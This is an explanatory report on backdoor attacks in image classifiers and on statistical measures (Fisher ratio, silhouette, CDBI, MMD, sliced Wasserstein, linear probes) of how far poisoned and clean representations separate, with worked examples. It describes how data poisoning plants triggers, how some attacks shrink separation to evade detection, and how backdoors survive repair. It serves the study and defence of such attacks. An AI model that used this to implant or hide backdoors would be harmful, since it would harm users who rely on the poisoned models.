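# Measuring how far backdoored and clean inputs separate inside a neural network, and what the measures say about backdoor robustness

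## Backdoors, representations and the idea of separation

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built what became the standard example, a network that reads US traffic signs but mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a sticker on it about the size of a Post-it note. When the sticker was a yellow square, the network misread 90.3% of the stop signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a user who checked it on clean images would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

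Accuracy tests miss backdoors, so much of the research on defence examines the activations that an input produces in the network's layers. Activations from inputs with the trigger often lie apart from those of clean inputs. Researchers measure this separation to find backdoors and to judge how well an attack evades detection. The conclusions they can draw depend on which inputs they compare and which kind of robustness they are assessing.

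### From poisoned images to a working backdoor

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 5,000 training images per class. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify every image with a small patch in the corner as "bird", the target class. The attacker puts the patch on some photographs of cats, trucks and so on (the source classes), changes their labels to "bird" and adds these poisoned samples to the training set. The victim trains a network on the mixture, and it learns to classify images with the patch as birds. Once the network is in use, anyone who knows the patch can add it to a new photograph to make a triggered input. In some attacks, triggered inputs look quite different from the poisoned samples.

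The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran a patch attack of this kind on ResNet18, a widely used convolutional image network. At a poisoning rate of 5% (2,500 CIFAR-10 images), the ASR was 100% and the accuracy on clean images was 94.5%, compared with 94.7% for a benign model, which has the same task but no backdoor. At 0.3% (150 images), the ASR was still 100% and clean accuracy was no lower than the benign model's.

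Both rates need a second look when one compares papers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, describe 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images as 5%, because they count against the 5,000 images of a single label; against the whole training set the figure is 0.5%. The ASR has two versions as well. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, leave out test images that already belong to the target class:

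ASR = Pr[ F(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

Here F is the network, T adds the trigger to an image x, y is the true class and t is the target class. The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, averages over all test images instead. On a balanced test set with ten classes, a benign model that ignores the trigger would score about 10% on the survey's formula and close to zero on Turner and colleagues' formula.

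How much the attacker controls also varies. In one scenario from Gu and colleagues, the user outsources training to a party that may set the weights however it likes, as long as the finished network passes the user's accuracy check. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) assumes a weaker attacker, who can alter only a small part of the training data, which the victim then uses to train a model from scratch. Other attacks edit the weights of a finished model and need no poisoned data. Defenders also differ in what they can access. Some hold the training set and can read the network's internals, some have only the model, and some can only query it. A defender without the training set cannot compare poisoned with clean training samples.

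A weakness of the patch attack on CIFAR-10 is that its poisoned images are visibly mislabelled, such as a truck labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues put 100 such images among 50,000 and used a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images to rank the whole set by how poorly each image fitted its label. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 or so that fitted worst. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem by keeping every label plausible. When Turner and colleagues simply added the trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. A network can recognise a bird by its bird features, so learning the patch helps it little. Their successful attacks altered the poisoned images to make them harder to recognise, so that the trigger was easier to learn than the image's own features.

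"Hidden trigger" has a broad and a narrow meaning in this literature. In the broad sense, nearly every trigger is hidden, since the defender does not know what it is. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) use the narrow sense, in which the trigger does not appear in the training images at all and the images are correctly labelled. The attacker first shows the trigger when the model is in use. In their tests on networks adapted from an existing model, a trigger covering less than 2% of the picture cut accuracy on unseen images from 98% to 40%. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) extended this kind of attack to networks trained from scratch. An "invisible" trigger, by contrast, may well be present in the training images, for instance as a slight warping, but people do not notice it.

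### What a representation is

A classifier F can be split into two parts, F(x) = g(f(x)). The feature extractor f contains every layer except the last and turns an image x into a vector z = f(x), called the image's representation. The prediction layer g turns z into a class. In the network that Gu and colleagues used for handwritten digits, the last hidden layer has 512 neurons, so each image's representation is a list of 512 numbers. The prediction layer uses them to compute ten scores, one per digit.

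The prediction layer is usually linear. It gives class c the score w_c · z + b_c, where w_c is a vector of weights and b_c a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. One can also take the representation from an earlier layer; *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) defines a separate map from input to representation for every depth. Two groups of images that lie apart at one layer may not lie apart at another, and an image's representation changes whenever the weights that produce it change.

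*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a region of representation space that contains every vector the prediction layer assigns to the target class. An attack succeeds if triggered inputs land anywhere in that region. Clean images of the target class also lie there, but they need not fill it. If the target class is "bird", a triggered image of a truck could land among the clean bird images or far from all of them, and the network would output "bird" either way. Whether triggered and clean inputs mix therefore has to be measured separately from whether the attack succeeds.

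### The latent separability assumption

The usual answer has been that they do not mix. Qi and colleagues state this as the latent separability assumption. Take a poisoned training set and a model F = g(f(x)) that someone has trained on it in the ordinary way. For each class c, collect the representations of all training samples that carry the label c, whether or not the label is true:

H_c = { f(x_i) : the label of x_i is c }

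The assumption is that for the target class t, the set H_t falls into separate clusters of poisoned and clean samples, while for every other class H_c forms a single cluster. A defender needs the second condition as well as the first, because if other classes also formed two clusters, a split would no longer identify the target class. A family of detectors relies on this assumption, and Qi and colleagues themselves constructed attacks that violate it.

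The assumption concerns learned representations, not the images themselves. Tran and colleagues compared 5,000 correctly labelled training examples with 500 poisoned ones under the same label. They could not tell the two groups apart by their raw pixels but could by the network's representations, though only along a well-chosen direction. The lengths of the representation vectors still overlapped heavily.

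Abbasi and colleagues, by contrast, say that triggered inputs in a patch attack are absorbed into the target class in representation space, so they are hard to separate from clean ones by clustering. Measurements of patch attacks suggest the opposite. Qi and colleagues plotted target-class samples of CIFAR-10 under a range of established attacks and saw two groups each time, and Tajalli and colleagues rate patch and blending attacks as leaving a large trace in representation space. The claim and the measurements conflict less if "absorbed" means only that triggered inputs cross into the region where the output is the target class.

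Why should the clusters form at all? Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call heuristic and complementary.

One is that the trigger's signal overwhelms everything else, an idea they take from Tran and colleagues. A little algebra shows how it works. Adding the trigger moves the representation from f(x) to f(x) + d, where d is a displacement that may differ from image to image. Suppose the network is confident that a certain picture shows a cat, so that "cat" leads "bird" by a margin m. The trigger flips the answer only if

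(w_bird − w_cat) · d > m

The patch has to work on nearly every image, including those the network classifies most confidently, so training favours a displacement large enough to overcome the largest margins. Abad and colleagues found that the average displacement raised the target's score strongly and the other scores only a little. Only poisoned samples contain this oversized component, which separates them from the clean bird images.

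The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule. Recognising birds and recognising the patch are nearly unrelated tasks, so a network that does both need not represent their inputs alike. The failed clean-label attempt of Turner and colleagues fits this account, since the network did not rely on the patch when it could reach the right label without it. *FLARE* (2024), a study of how to clean poisoned datasets, likewise argues that methods based on separation have worked partly because the backdoors were easy to learn.

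*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) presents an earlier version of the idea. In that version, poisoned and clean samples also get the same label for different reasons, but the poisoned samples keep features of their source class alongside the trigger, whereas a pure shortcut would not use the source class. The earlier version seems right for at least one attack, WaNet, which uses a slight warping as its trigger. Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet's poisoned samples split into subgroups by source class.

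The explanations also differ on what would make the clusters merge. If a dominant signal causes the gap, weakening that signal should narrow it. If a shortcut causes the gap, it should narrow when the backdoor depends on the image's content as well as the trigger. Qi and colleagues applied both ideas and reduced the separation, but they note that doing so can also lower the ASR.

### Three comparisons that go by one name

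Papers speak of separation between "clean" and "backdoored" data when they may mean any of three comparisons.

The latent separability assumption concerns poisoned samples and clean samples of the target class inside one model. This report calls comparing them the same-label comparison, because all the samples carry the same label. If the target class is "bird", for example, the question is whether the model represents the poisoned samples labelled "bird" among the clean images of birds or apart from them.

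A paired comparison measures the displacement d between an input and its own clean version inside one model. Gu and colleagues made an averaged version of this comparison for one of their backdoored traffic-sign networks. They averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer over clean signs and over triggered signs, and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. A paired comparison does not determine the result of a same-label comparison. If the trigger moves a truck's activations into the middle of the birds' activations, the displacement is large but there is no same-label separation.

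The groups being compared can also differ between attacks. In the attack of Saha and colleagues, a poisoned sample looks like an ordinary image of the target class and contains no trigger, while a triggered input is a source-class image with the trigger on it. They therefore plot four groups: clean target, clean source, triggered source and poisoned target. In some other attacks, the trigger is weaker in the training images than at the time of use, so a score for poisoned samples may not hold for triggered inputs. If the attacker edits the weights directly, there are no poisoned samples and the same-label comparison cannot be made.

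The cross-model comparison compares a backdoored model with a benign one, because a pattern on an image changes the activations of any network. On traffic signs, Gu and colleagues' yellow square sticker lowered the accuracy of their benign network from 90.0% to 82.0%. In a network with a backdoor that assigns triggered signs to various wrong classes, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The sticker alone caused the first drop, so only the drop beyond that counts as evidence of a backdoor.

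Tajalli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to activations. For each channel of a convolutional layer, they compute the trigger-activated change (TAC), the average amount by which the trigger alters the channel's output. They do this for both the backdoored and the benign model and take the ratio of the two values. A full comparison therefore has four cells, with clean and triggered inputs each run through both models. The ratio is a fair comparison only if a given channel has a similar function in both networks, which separate training runs do not guarantee.

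### Three kinds of robustness

"Backdoor robustness" covers three properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Resistance to implanting is how hard it is to get a working backdoor into a model. It is measured by the ASR an attack reaches with a given amount of poisoned data or attacker control, and it depends on both the network and the attack. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Tajalli and colleagues, WaNet reached an ASR of 98.5% on ResNet18 and 99.4% on VGG16, another convolutional network, but only 22.1% on ViT-Small, a transformer. The transformer was also the weaker classifier, with a clean accuracy of about 80%, so architecture may not fully explain the difference.

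Detectability is how easily a defender can tell that a dataset, a model or a single input is involved in a backdoor. It depends on what the defender can see. One detector's failure is only weak evidence that a backdoor is hard to detect, since another detector might succeed.

Removability is how easily a repair can disable the backdoor while leaving the model useful. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their US sign reader on Swedish signs, and the backdoor survived, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Even a low ASR after repair does not by itself show that the backdoor is gone. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that backdoor behaviour can return quickly in models that seemed clean after repair, and adds that average accuracy can hide how much a repair has harmed individual classes. Abad and colleagues report that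 after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance, other patterns still sent more than 90% of inputs to the target class. Specially computed perturbations can also fool networks without a backdoor, so that figure alone does not show that the planted mechanism survived. Their case depends on the further finding that these patterns shift representations in the same direction as the original trigger.

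A high separation score means that a backdoor is easier to implant but also easier to detect. A trigger with a strong signal of its own is easy for a network to learn, so an attacker needs only a few poisoned images. The same signal gathers the poisoned samples into a cluster that a defender can find.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the backdoor may be well hidden or the model may not have learned it. Tajalli and colleagues found both cases when they tested Adap-Patch, one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to reduce separation. On CIFAR-10, the attack produced only weak clusters at poisoning rates of 0.3% and 5%, but its ASR was 92.2% at the lower rate and 30.1% at the higher one.

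It is unclear whether greater separation makes a backdoor easier or harder to remove. If a few neurons respond only to the trigger, as in the traffic-sign network, a defender knows which neurons to remove. But a repair that eliminates the separation for the known trigger may still let other patterns reach the region that trigger led to.

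## Distance and cluster measures of separation

A plot can show that poisoned and clean samples lie apart, but comparing attacks or models requires a number that measures the separation. Researchers have borrowed several such measures from statistics. One grows with the distance between the centres of two groups, another with the gap relative to the width of the groups, and a third with any difference between two distributions.

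To illustrate all of these measures, suppose a representation is a single number instead of a list of 512. Three clean photographs of birds have the values -1, 0 and 1. Three poisoned photographs of trucks, labelled "bird", have the values 3, 4 and 5. B is the set of clean target-class representations, P is the set of poisoned ones, and μ_B and μ_P are their means. The example uses the same-label comparison, but most of the formulas work for any two groups.

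### Distance between means

The simplest measure is the length of the line between the two centres:

distance between means = ‖μ_P − μ_B‖

In the example it is 4 − 0 = 4. It starts at zero and has no upper limit, and a higher value means more separation.

How the backdoored and clean groups were chosen affects what the distance between them measures. *Kill it with FIRE* distinguishes paired comparisons, which are possible with the trigger or with matched images, from subtracting one group's mean from the other's, which is the only option when the sets are unmatched. If the trigger shifts all representations in about the same way, averaging removes the peculiarities of single images and leaves the common shift, but only if the two sets contain similar images. If one set shows birds and the other trucks, the difference between the means also contains whatever the network still represents about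 trucks.

Displacements can also cancel when averaged. If a trigger moves one image by +4 and another by -4, the average displacement is zero even though each image moved by 4. An evaluator who has clean and triggered versions of the same inputs should therefore report both the average length of the displacements and the length of the average displacement.

Another weakness of the distance between means is that it depends on the scale of the representations. Doubling every number in a network's representations and halving the weights of its prediction layer doubles the distance but leaves all the outputs the same. A distance of 4 in one network and 8 in another may therefore reflect the same degree of separation.

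### Fisher ratio and Mahalanobis distance

Dividing by the spread of the groups solves the problem of scale. The Fisher discriminant ratio, for values along one direction, is

J = (μ_P − μ_B)² / (σ_P² + σ_B²)

where σ² is the variance of a group. For the clean values the variance is ((-1)² + 0² + 1²) / 3 = 2/3, and the poisoned values have the same variance around their own mean. So J = 16 / (2/3 + 2/3) = 12. These are population variances, which divide by the number of points. With sample variances, which divide by one less, each variance is 1 and J is 8, so two papers can report different ratios for the same data. J runs from zero upward, and higher means more separation.

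Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so one has to choose a direction before computing the ratio. The direction that gives the largest J is

w = (Σ_P + Σ_B)⁻¹ (μ_P − μ_B)

where Σ_P and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the groups, which record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. This direction often differs from the straight line between the means, because it avoids coordinates in which the samples vary a lot anyway.

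The Mahalanobis distance makes the same correction without an explicit choice of direction:

D = √( (μ_P − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_P − μ_B) )

Here Σ is a covariance matrix for the data, usually the average of the two groups' matrices. In the example, D = 4 / √(2/3) = 4.90. Its square is 24, twice the Fisher ratio, because the Fisher ratio divides by the sum of the two variances and D² divides by their average.

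A two-dimensional example shows why the covariance matters. Suppose the representations of birds have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis, perhaps because of lighting, and 0.5 along the other, and that the poisoned samples have the same spread. A trigger that shifts representations by 4 gives D = 0.4 if the shift is along the wide axis and D = 8 if it is along the narrow one, although the plain distance between the means is 4 in both cases. This difference between D and the plain distance matters for Tran and colleagues' groups, which separated only along a well-chosen direction.

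If both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the Mahalanobis distance D between their means fully determines how much they overlap. The best possible classifier then has an error rate of Φ(−D/2) on groups of equal size, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For D = 4.90 that is about 0.7%. According to *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a detector called SCAn makes this assumption, modeling the poisoned and clean samples of an infected class as two Gaussians with equal variance and different means.

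If the assumption fails, both measures can be badly wrong. Two groups with the same mean have a Fisher ratio and a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even if one is tightly clustered and the other forms a wide ring around it.

The same formula gives the distance of a single sample z from the clean group if z replaces μ_P and the clean covariance replaces Σ. This version needs no poisoned samples, but it needs many clean ones. In 512 dimensions, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and it has no inverse if it is estimated from fewer than 513 samples.

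### Silhouette score and Davies-Bouldin index

Cluster measures compare how compact the groups are with how far apart they lie. The silhouette score does so point by point. For a point z, let a be the average distance to the other members of its own group and b the average distance to the members of the other group. Then

s(z) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The clean value 1 is at distances 2 and 1 from the clean values -1 and 0, so a = 1.5. Its distances to the poisoned values 3, 4 and 5 are 2, 3 and 4, so b = 3 and s = (3 - 1.5) / 3 = 0.5. The clean values 0 and -1 have scores of 0.75 and 0.70. By symmetry, the poisoned values 3, 4 and 5 have scores of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.70. The silhouette score of the whole set is the mean over all points, 0.65.

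A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near zero means that points are about as close to the other group as to their own. A negative score means that points are on average closer to the other group. The formula allows any value from -1 to 1, although Qi and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. Tajalli and colleagues report a few values slightly below zero.

The silhouette score does not depend on scale, and it levels off as the groups move apart. When the poisoned trucks move from around 4 to around 400, the mean silhouette rises from 0.65 to almost 1, while the distance between means grows a hundredfold. The score also favours round clusters. Two long, thin groups lying side by side can get a low score without touching, because the ends of each group are far from each other.

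The Davies-Bouldin index uses the centres instead of all the pairs. Let S(A) be the average distance of the points in a group A from their mean, and M the distance between the two means. For two groups,

DBI = (S(B) + S(P)) / M(B, P)

In the example, both average distances are (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 2/3, so DBI = (2/3 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.33. The direction is reversed here, so a lower value means more separation. The minimum is zero, and the index grows without limit as the means approach each other. For more than two clusters, the original index averages each cluster's highest ratio with any other cluster.

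### Poisoned samples that split by source class

Suppose the attacker in the example poisons photographs of cats as well as trucks, and the network gives the cats the values -5, -4 and -3. The clean birds, at -1, 0 and 1, now lie between the two poisoned groups. Every poisoned point is at least 2 away from every clean one, and the simple rule "poisoned if the value is more than 2 away from zero" classifies all nine points correctly.

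The measures come out very differently. The mean of the six poisoned values is (3 + 4 + 5 − 5 − 4 − 3) / 6 = 0, which is also the clean mean. The distance between means is therefore zero, and so are the Fisher ratio and the Mahalanobis distance between the groups. The Davies-Bouldin index now divides by zero, which corresponds to complete overlap. The silhouette takes more work:

| Value | Group | a, b and s with trucks only | a, b and s with trucks and cats |
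|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | clean bird | 1.5, 5, 0.70 | 1.5, 4, 0.63 |
| 0 | clean bird | 1, 4, 0.75 | 1, 4, 0.75 |
| 1 | clean bird | 1.5, 3, 0.50 | 1.5, 4, 0.63 |
| 3 | poisoned truck | 1.5, 3, 0.50 | 4.8, 3, -0.38 |
| 4 | poisoned truck | 1, 4, 0.75 | 5.2, 4, -0.23 |
| 5 | poisoned truck | 1.5, 5, 0.70 | 6, 5, -0.17 |
| -3, -4, -5 | poisoned cats | | as for 3, 4 and 5 |
| Mean | | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The poisoned trucks are now in the same group as the distant poisoned cats. The truck at 3 is on average 4.8 away from the other five poisoned points (at distances of 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8), but only 3 away from the clean birds. Its silhouette therefore becomes negative, even though its nearest neighbours are all trucks.

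The problem comes from treating all poisoned samples as one cluster. If trucks and cats are separate clusters, and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster, the mean silhouette over the nine points is 0.63, close to its value without the cats.

Exact cancellation like this would be a rare coincidence in 512 dimensions, but the Fisher ratio can understate separation without it. If the poisoned cats are instead at 9, 10 and 11, they are on the same side as the trucks and even further from the birds. The poisoned mean moves to 7, but the poisoned variance rises from 0.67 to 9.67 because it now includes the distance between trucks and cats. The Fisher ratio falls from 12 to 49 / 10.33 = 4.7, which indicates less separation even though the added poisoned samples are easier to tell from birds.

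The same can happen in practice with WaNet, a warping attack whose poisoned samples split into subgroups by source class. Tajalli and colleagues point out that this fragmentation lowers the attack's silhouette score. A reader could mistake the lower score for a sign that the poisoned samples mix with the clean ones, when it comes from the poisoned samples being spread across subgroups.

Group sizes also affect the result. If each of the three clean values occurs 100 times, there are 300 clean points and still six poisoned ones, at ±3, ±4 and ±5. The mean silhouette rises from 0.05 to 0.76 because almost all the points in the average are now clean, but the average for the poisoned points stays at -0.26. In a target class with 5,000 clean images and 150 poisoned ones, an overall mean is of little use for judging the poisoned samples, so it helps to report the mean for each group.

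#### CDBI

Tajalli and colleagues introduced the Class-Specific Davies-Bouldin Index (CDBI) for this problem. It divides the poisoned samples by their source class, compares each part with the clean target class, and averages:

CDBI = average over source classes p of (S(B) + S(P_p)) / M(B, P_p)

P_p is the set of poisoned samples that came from class p. In the example, the trucks are on average 2/3 from their mean of 4, and the cats are on average 2/3 from their mean of -4. Both ratios are (2/3 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.33, so their average is also 0.33. CDBI is the same with and without the cats. As with the ordinary index, higher values mean more overlap.

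CDBI fixes this problem only when the poisoned samples split by source class. If the poisoned samples at ±4 were all trucks, half seen from the left and half from the right, CDBI would divide by zero just as the pooled index does. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample comes from the target class, so there is only one poisoned group and CDBI reduces to the ordinary two-group index.

A single class can also dominate a plain average of ratios. Suppose eight of nine source classes have a ratio of 0.33, and the mean of the ninth is only 0.1 away from the clean mean, with the same spread. The ninth ratio is 1.33 / 0.1 = 13.3, and CDBI is 1.8, which suggests heavy overlap even though eight of the nine classes are well separated. Tajalli and colleagues report values from 0.26 to 24, and the individual ratios would show whether a very high value reflects all classes or one. Small groups distort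 CDBI in a different way, because a group of one has zero spread, which lowers its ratio. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 150 poisoned images drawn evenly from the source classes leave one or two per class.

Tajalli and colleagues computed the silhouette score and CDBI after reducing the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a plotting method that tries to keep neighbours together but does not preserve distances. To check how much this matters, they recomputed CDBI on several versions of the same representations. The ranking of the attacks hardly changed between t-SNE runs, but the values varied by 12 to 14%. The rankings on t-SNE and on the raw 512-dimensional representations agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.52 on CIFAR-10, 0.53 on CIFAR-100 and 0.84 on Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs. They advise using CDBI to compare attacks within one stated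 embedding and attaching no meaning to its absolute value.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

All the measures so far summarise a group by its centre, its spread or its average distances. The alternative is to compare the two full distributions. Familiar measures for this, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, work badly here. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) points out that the two groups of representations may not occupy the same region and that their densities may be unknown. When the groups do not overlap, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, and the related Jensen-Shannon divergence takes its maximum value, ln 2, however large the gap between them is.

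Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids densities by comparing pairs of points. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two points. *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization* (2021) states the usual formula, which in words is

MMD² = (average k within B) + (average k within P) − 2 × (average k between B and P)

MMD is large when the points in each group resemble one another more than they resemble the points in the other group. Its within-group averages include each point paired with itself.

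The choice of kernel decides what the measure can detect. With the plain product k(x, y) = x · y, the formula collapses to the squared distance between the means: 16 for the trucks alone, zero once the cats join. A common alternative is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp( −(x − y)² / 2h² )

where h is a width that the user sets. It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards zero as they move apart, so MMD² lies between 0 and 2. With h = 1, the average similarity within the clean group is 0.633, the same as within the trucks, and the average between the groups is 0.018. That gives MMD² = 0.633 + 0.633 − 0.035 = 1.23. With the cats added, similarity within the poisoned group drops to 0.316, since trucks and cats do not resemble each other, and MMD² is 0.91. The measure still registers a large difference.

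In theory, MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, its value depends heavily on the kernel's width, so a reported MMD is hard to interpret without its kernel and width. With h = 10, all nine points look similar, and MMD² falls from 0.15 for the trucks alone to 0.016 with the cats. For a very wide kernel, MMD² approaches the squared distance between the means divided by h², so the cancellation returns. For a very narrow kernel, each point resembles only itself, and MMD² approaches 1/3 + 1/3 for any two groups of three distinct points, wherever they lie.

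Energy distance needs no width. It uses the distances themselves:

ED² = 2 × (average distance between B and P) − (average distance within B) − (average distance within P)

The squared energy distance is 8 − 0.89 − 0.89 = 6.22 for the trucks alone and 8 − 0.89 − 4.44 = 2.67 with the cats. *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks* prints the formula with the signs reversed, which would make the squared distance negative. Like the distance between means, energy distance has the weakness of growing with the scale of the representation.

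### Wasserstein distance and its sliced versions

The Wasserstein distance treats one group as a pile of earth and measures how far one has to move it to turn it into the other group. Doan and colleagues use the version known as Wasserstein-2:

W₂(B, P) = √( smallest possible average of ‖x − z‖² )

The minimum is over all ways of matching the mass of B with the mass of P. In one dimension, the best matching pairs the two groups in sorted order. The clean values -1, 0 and 1 go to 3, 4 and 5, so each moves by 4 and W₂ = 4.

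With the cats there are six poisoned points and three clean ones, so each clean point's mass is split equally between two of the poisoned points. Sorted matching pairs -1 with -5 and -4, 0 with -3 and 3, and 1 with 4 and 5. The distances are 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, their average square is 68 / 6 = 11.3, and W₂ = 3.37. This is a modest drop from 4, whereas the distance between means fell to zero.

W₂ reflects every kind of difference between two distributions, but it does not measure how much they overlap. Shifting the clean values -1, 0 and 1 by 1 gives 0, 1 and 2, so W₂ is 1 and the two groups share two values. Shifting the tighter group -0.1, 0 and 0.1 by 1 also gives a W₂ of 1, but none of the shifted values is near the original ones.

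In many dimensions there is no order in which to sort the points, and finding the best matching becomes expensive. A way round this came from computer graphics in 2011. As Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, explains, one can project the data onto many single directions and solve the easy one-dimensional problem along each. The result is the sliced-Wasserstein distance:

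SWD = √( average over directions θ of W₂(θ · B, θ · P)² )

Here θ · B is the set of numbers obtained by projecting every representation in B onto the direction θ. The full definition averages over all directions, and in practice a random sample of directions approximates that average.

Most random directions are uninformative in a high-dimensional space. Suppose P is a copy of B shifted by a vector of length 4. Their projections onto any direction at right angles to the shift are identical, and nearly all directions in 512 dimensions are almost at right angles to it. The average squared projection of the shift is 4² / 512, so the sliced distance is 4 / √512 ≈ 0.18, while the ordinary Wasserstein distance is 4. Doan and colleagues note that estimates usually need between 1,000 and 10,000 random directions.

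#### DSWD

Doan and colleagues therefore replaced the random directions with ones that the classifier itself uses, the prediction layer's weight vectors w_c. Their discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD) projects the representations onto these vectors, after normalisation:

DSWD = √( average over classes c of W₂(w_c · B, w_c · P)² )

For CIFAR-10, DSWD uses ten directions. Across 100 repetitions of a test with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, it varied far less than the estimate from random directions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it also gave higher distances than that estimate.

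DSWD does not measure separation in directions that have no effect on the prediction layer's scores. Suppose the two groups in the worked example lie 4 apart along the horizontal axis of a plane, and the network has two classes. DSWD is zero if both weight vectors are vertical, √((4² + 0²) / 2) = 2.83 if one is horizontal and the other vertical, and 4 if both are horizontal. A poisoned cluster could therefore lie far from the clean one in a direction that doesn't affect the scores, without raising DSWD. A clustering method applied to the full representation might still find it.

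This conflicts with a theorem in the same paper, where Doan and colleagues offer a proof that DSWD is a true distance, so that a value of zero would imply identical distributions. They assert in the proof that the projections lose no information. But ten numbers cannot determine a point in 512 dimensions, and even as many projections as dimensions do not generally determine a distribution. The rest of the proof correctly shows that DSWD is symmetric, is never negative and satisfies the triangle inequality. A DSWD of zero means only that, for each class taken separately, the two groups have the same distribution of scores, apart from the constants b_c.

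The distance also depends on which groups are compared. In its original form, the formula compares all clean images with triggered versions of the same images. If a trigger makes the network classify images of every class as "bird", the triggered images gather in one region while the clean ones are spread over ten classes. The distance would then be large even if the triggered images lay among the clean birds. For a same-label comparison, the clean set should contain only birds. Doan and colleagues compare images within one predicted class in their supplementary tests, using ordinary Wasserstein distances. As a reference value, they report that two random subsets of clean CIFAR-10 images were 0.027 apart on a normalised scale, since finite samples never match exactly.

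### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained to tell poisoned from clean samples by their representations. It learns a weight vector v and a constant c, gives each representation z the score v · z + c, and classifies the sample as poisoned if the score is above zero. Higher accuracy on held-out samples indicates that the groups are more separate along some direction.

Accuracy is the usual summary, but it is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. With 5,000 clean and 150 poisoned samples under the label "bird", a probe that classifies every sample as clean is 97.1% accurate. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the group sizes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

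When the trucks are the only poisoned inputs, a threshold at 2 classifies all six points correctly, so accuracy and AUROC are both 1. With the cats added, no single threshold gets more than six of the nine points right, which is no better than calling all nine poisoned. Every truck has a higher value than every bird, and every cat has a lower one, so AUROC is (9 + 0) / 18 = 0.5. A linear probe fails here, as does the distance between means, but a probe that can use the absolute value of z classifies every point correctly.

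Wang and colleagues describe a more natural case in which linear methods do poorly. For three pairs of clean and poisoned traffic signs with the same label, a support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin, was only 68% to 77% accurate. They argue that the two groups still lie in different linear subspaces, which is possible even when groups are not linearly separable. If the clean samples spread along the horizontal axis of a plane and the poisoned ones along the vertical axis, both centred on the same point, the means coincide and no straight line divides the groups, although they vary in completely different directions. The evidence for different subspaces is indirect, because the reported measurements show that each group is nearly flat but do not establish that the two flat regions differ.

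Conversely, a probe can find a difference that a cluster measure hardly registers. Qi and colleagues fitted a support vector machine to the representations from their own attacks, which had silhouette scores of about 0.1, and the distances from the boundary still showed two somewhat different distributions. A silhouette score can miss such a difference because it weights distances in all directions equally, while a probe can focus on the one direction that separates the groups.

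A linear boundary can easily overfit in a high-dimensional space. In 512 dimensions, it can divide any 513 points perfectly, whatever their labels, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Training accuracy can therefore be perfect even when backdoored and clean inputs don't differ systematically, so only accuracy on held-out samples is a usable measure of separation.

### What each measure needs

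All of these measures require inputs already sorted into clean and backdoored groups, which an evaluator who knows the attack can provide but a defender usually cannot. Tajalli and colleagues compute the silhouette score and CDBI from clean samples and the known poisoned training samples. For DSWD, they use clean data, the trigger and the weights of the prediction layer, and they compute it on triggered test inputs. Their silhouette and DSWD values therefore describe different groups of images. If an attack edits weights and poisons no data, only DSWD can be computed.

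In the table, "both groups" means clean data plus either a list of the poisoned samples or the trigger, which one can use to make triggered inputs. The last two columns give the values from the worked example.

| Measure | Range | More separation | Needs | Trucks only | Trucks and cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 upward | higher | both groups | 4 | 0 |
| Fisher ratio | 0 upward | higher | both groups | 12 | 0 |
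| Mahalanobis distance between means | 0 upward | higher | both groups, with enough samples to estimate a covariance | 4.90 | 0 |
| Silhouette score | -1 to 1 | higher | both groups | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Davies-Bouldin index | 0 upward | lower | both groups | 0.33 | unbounded |
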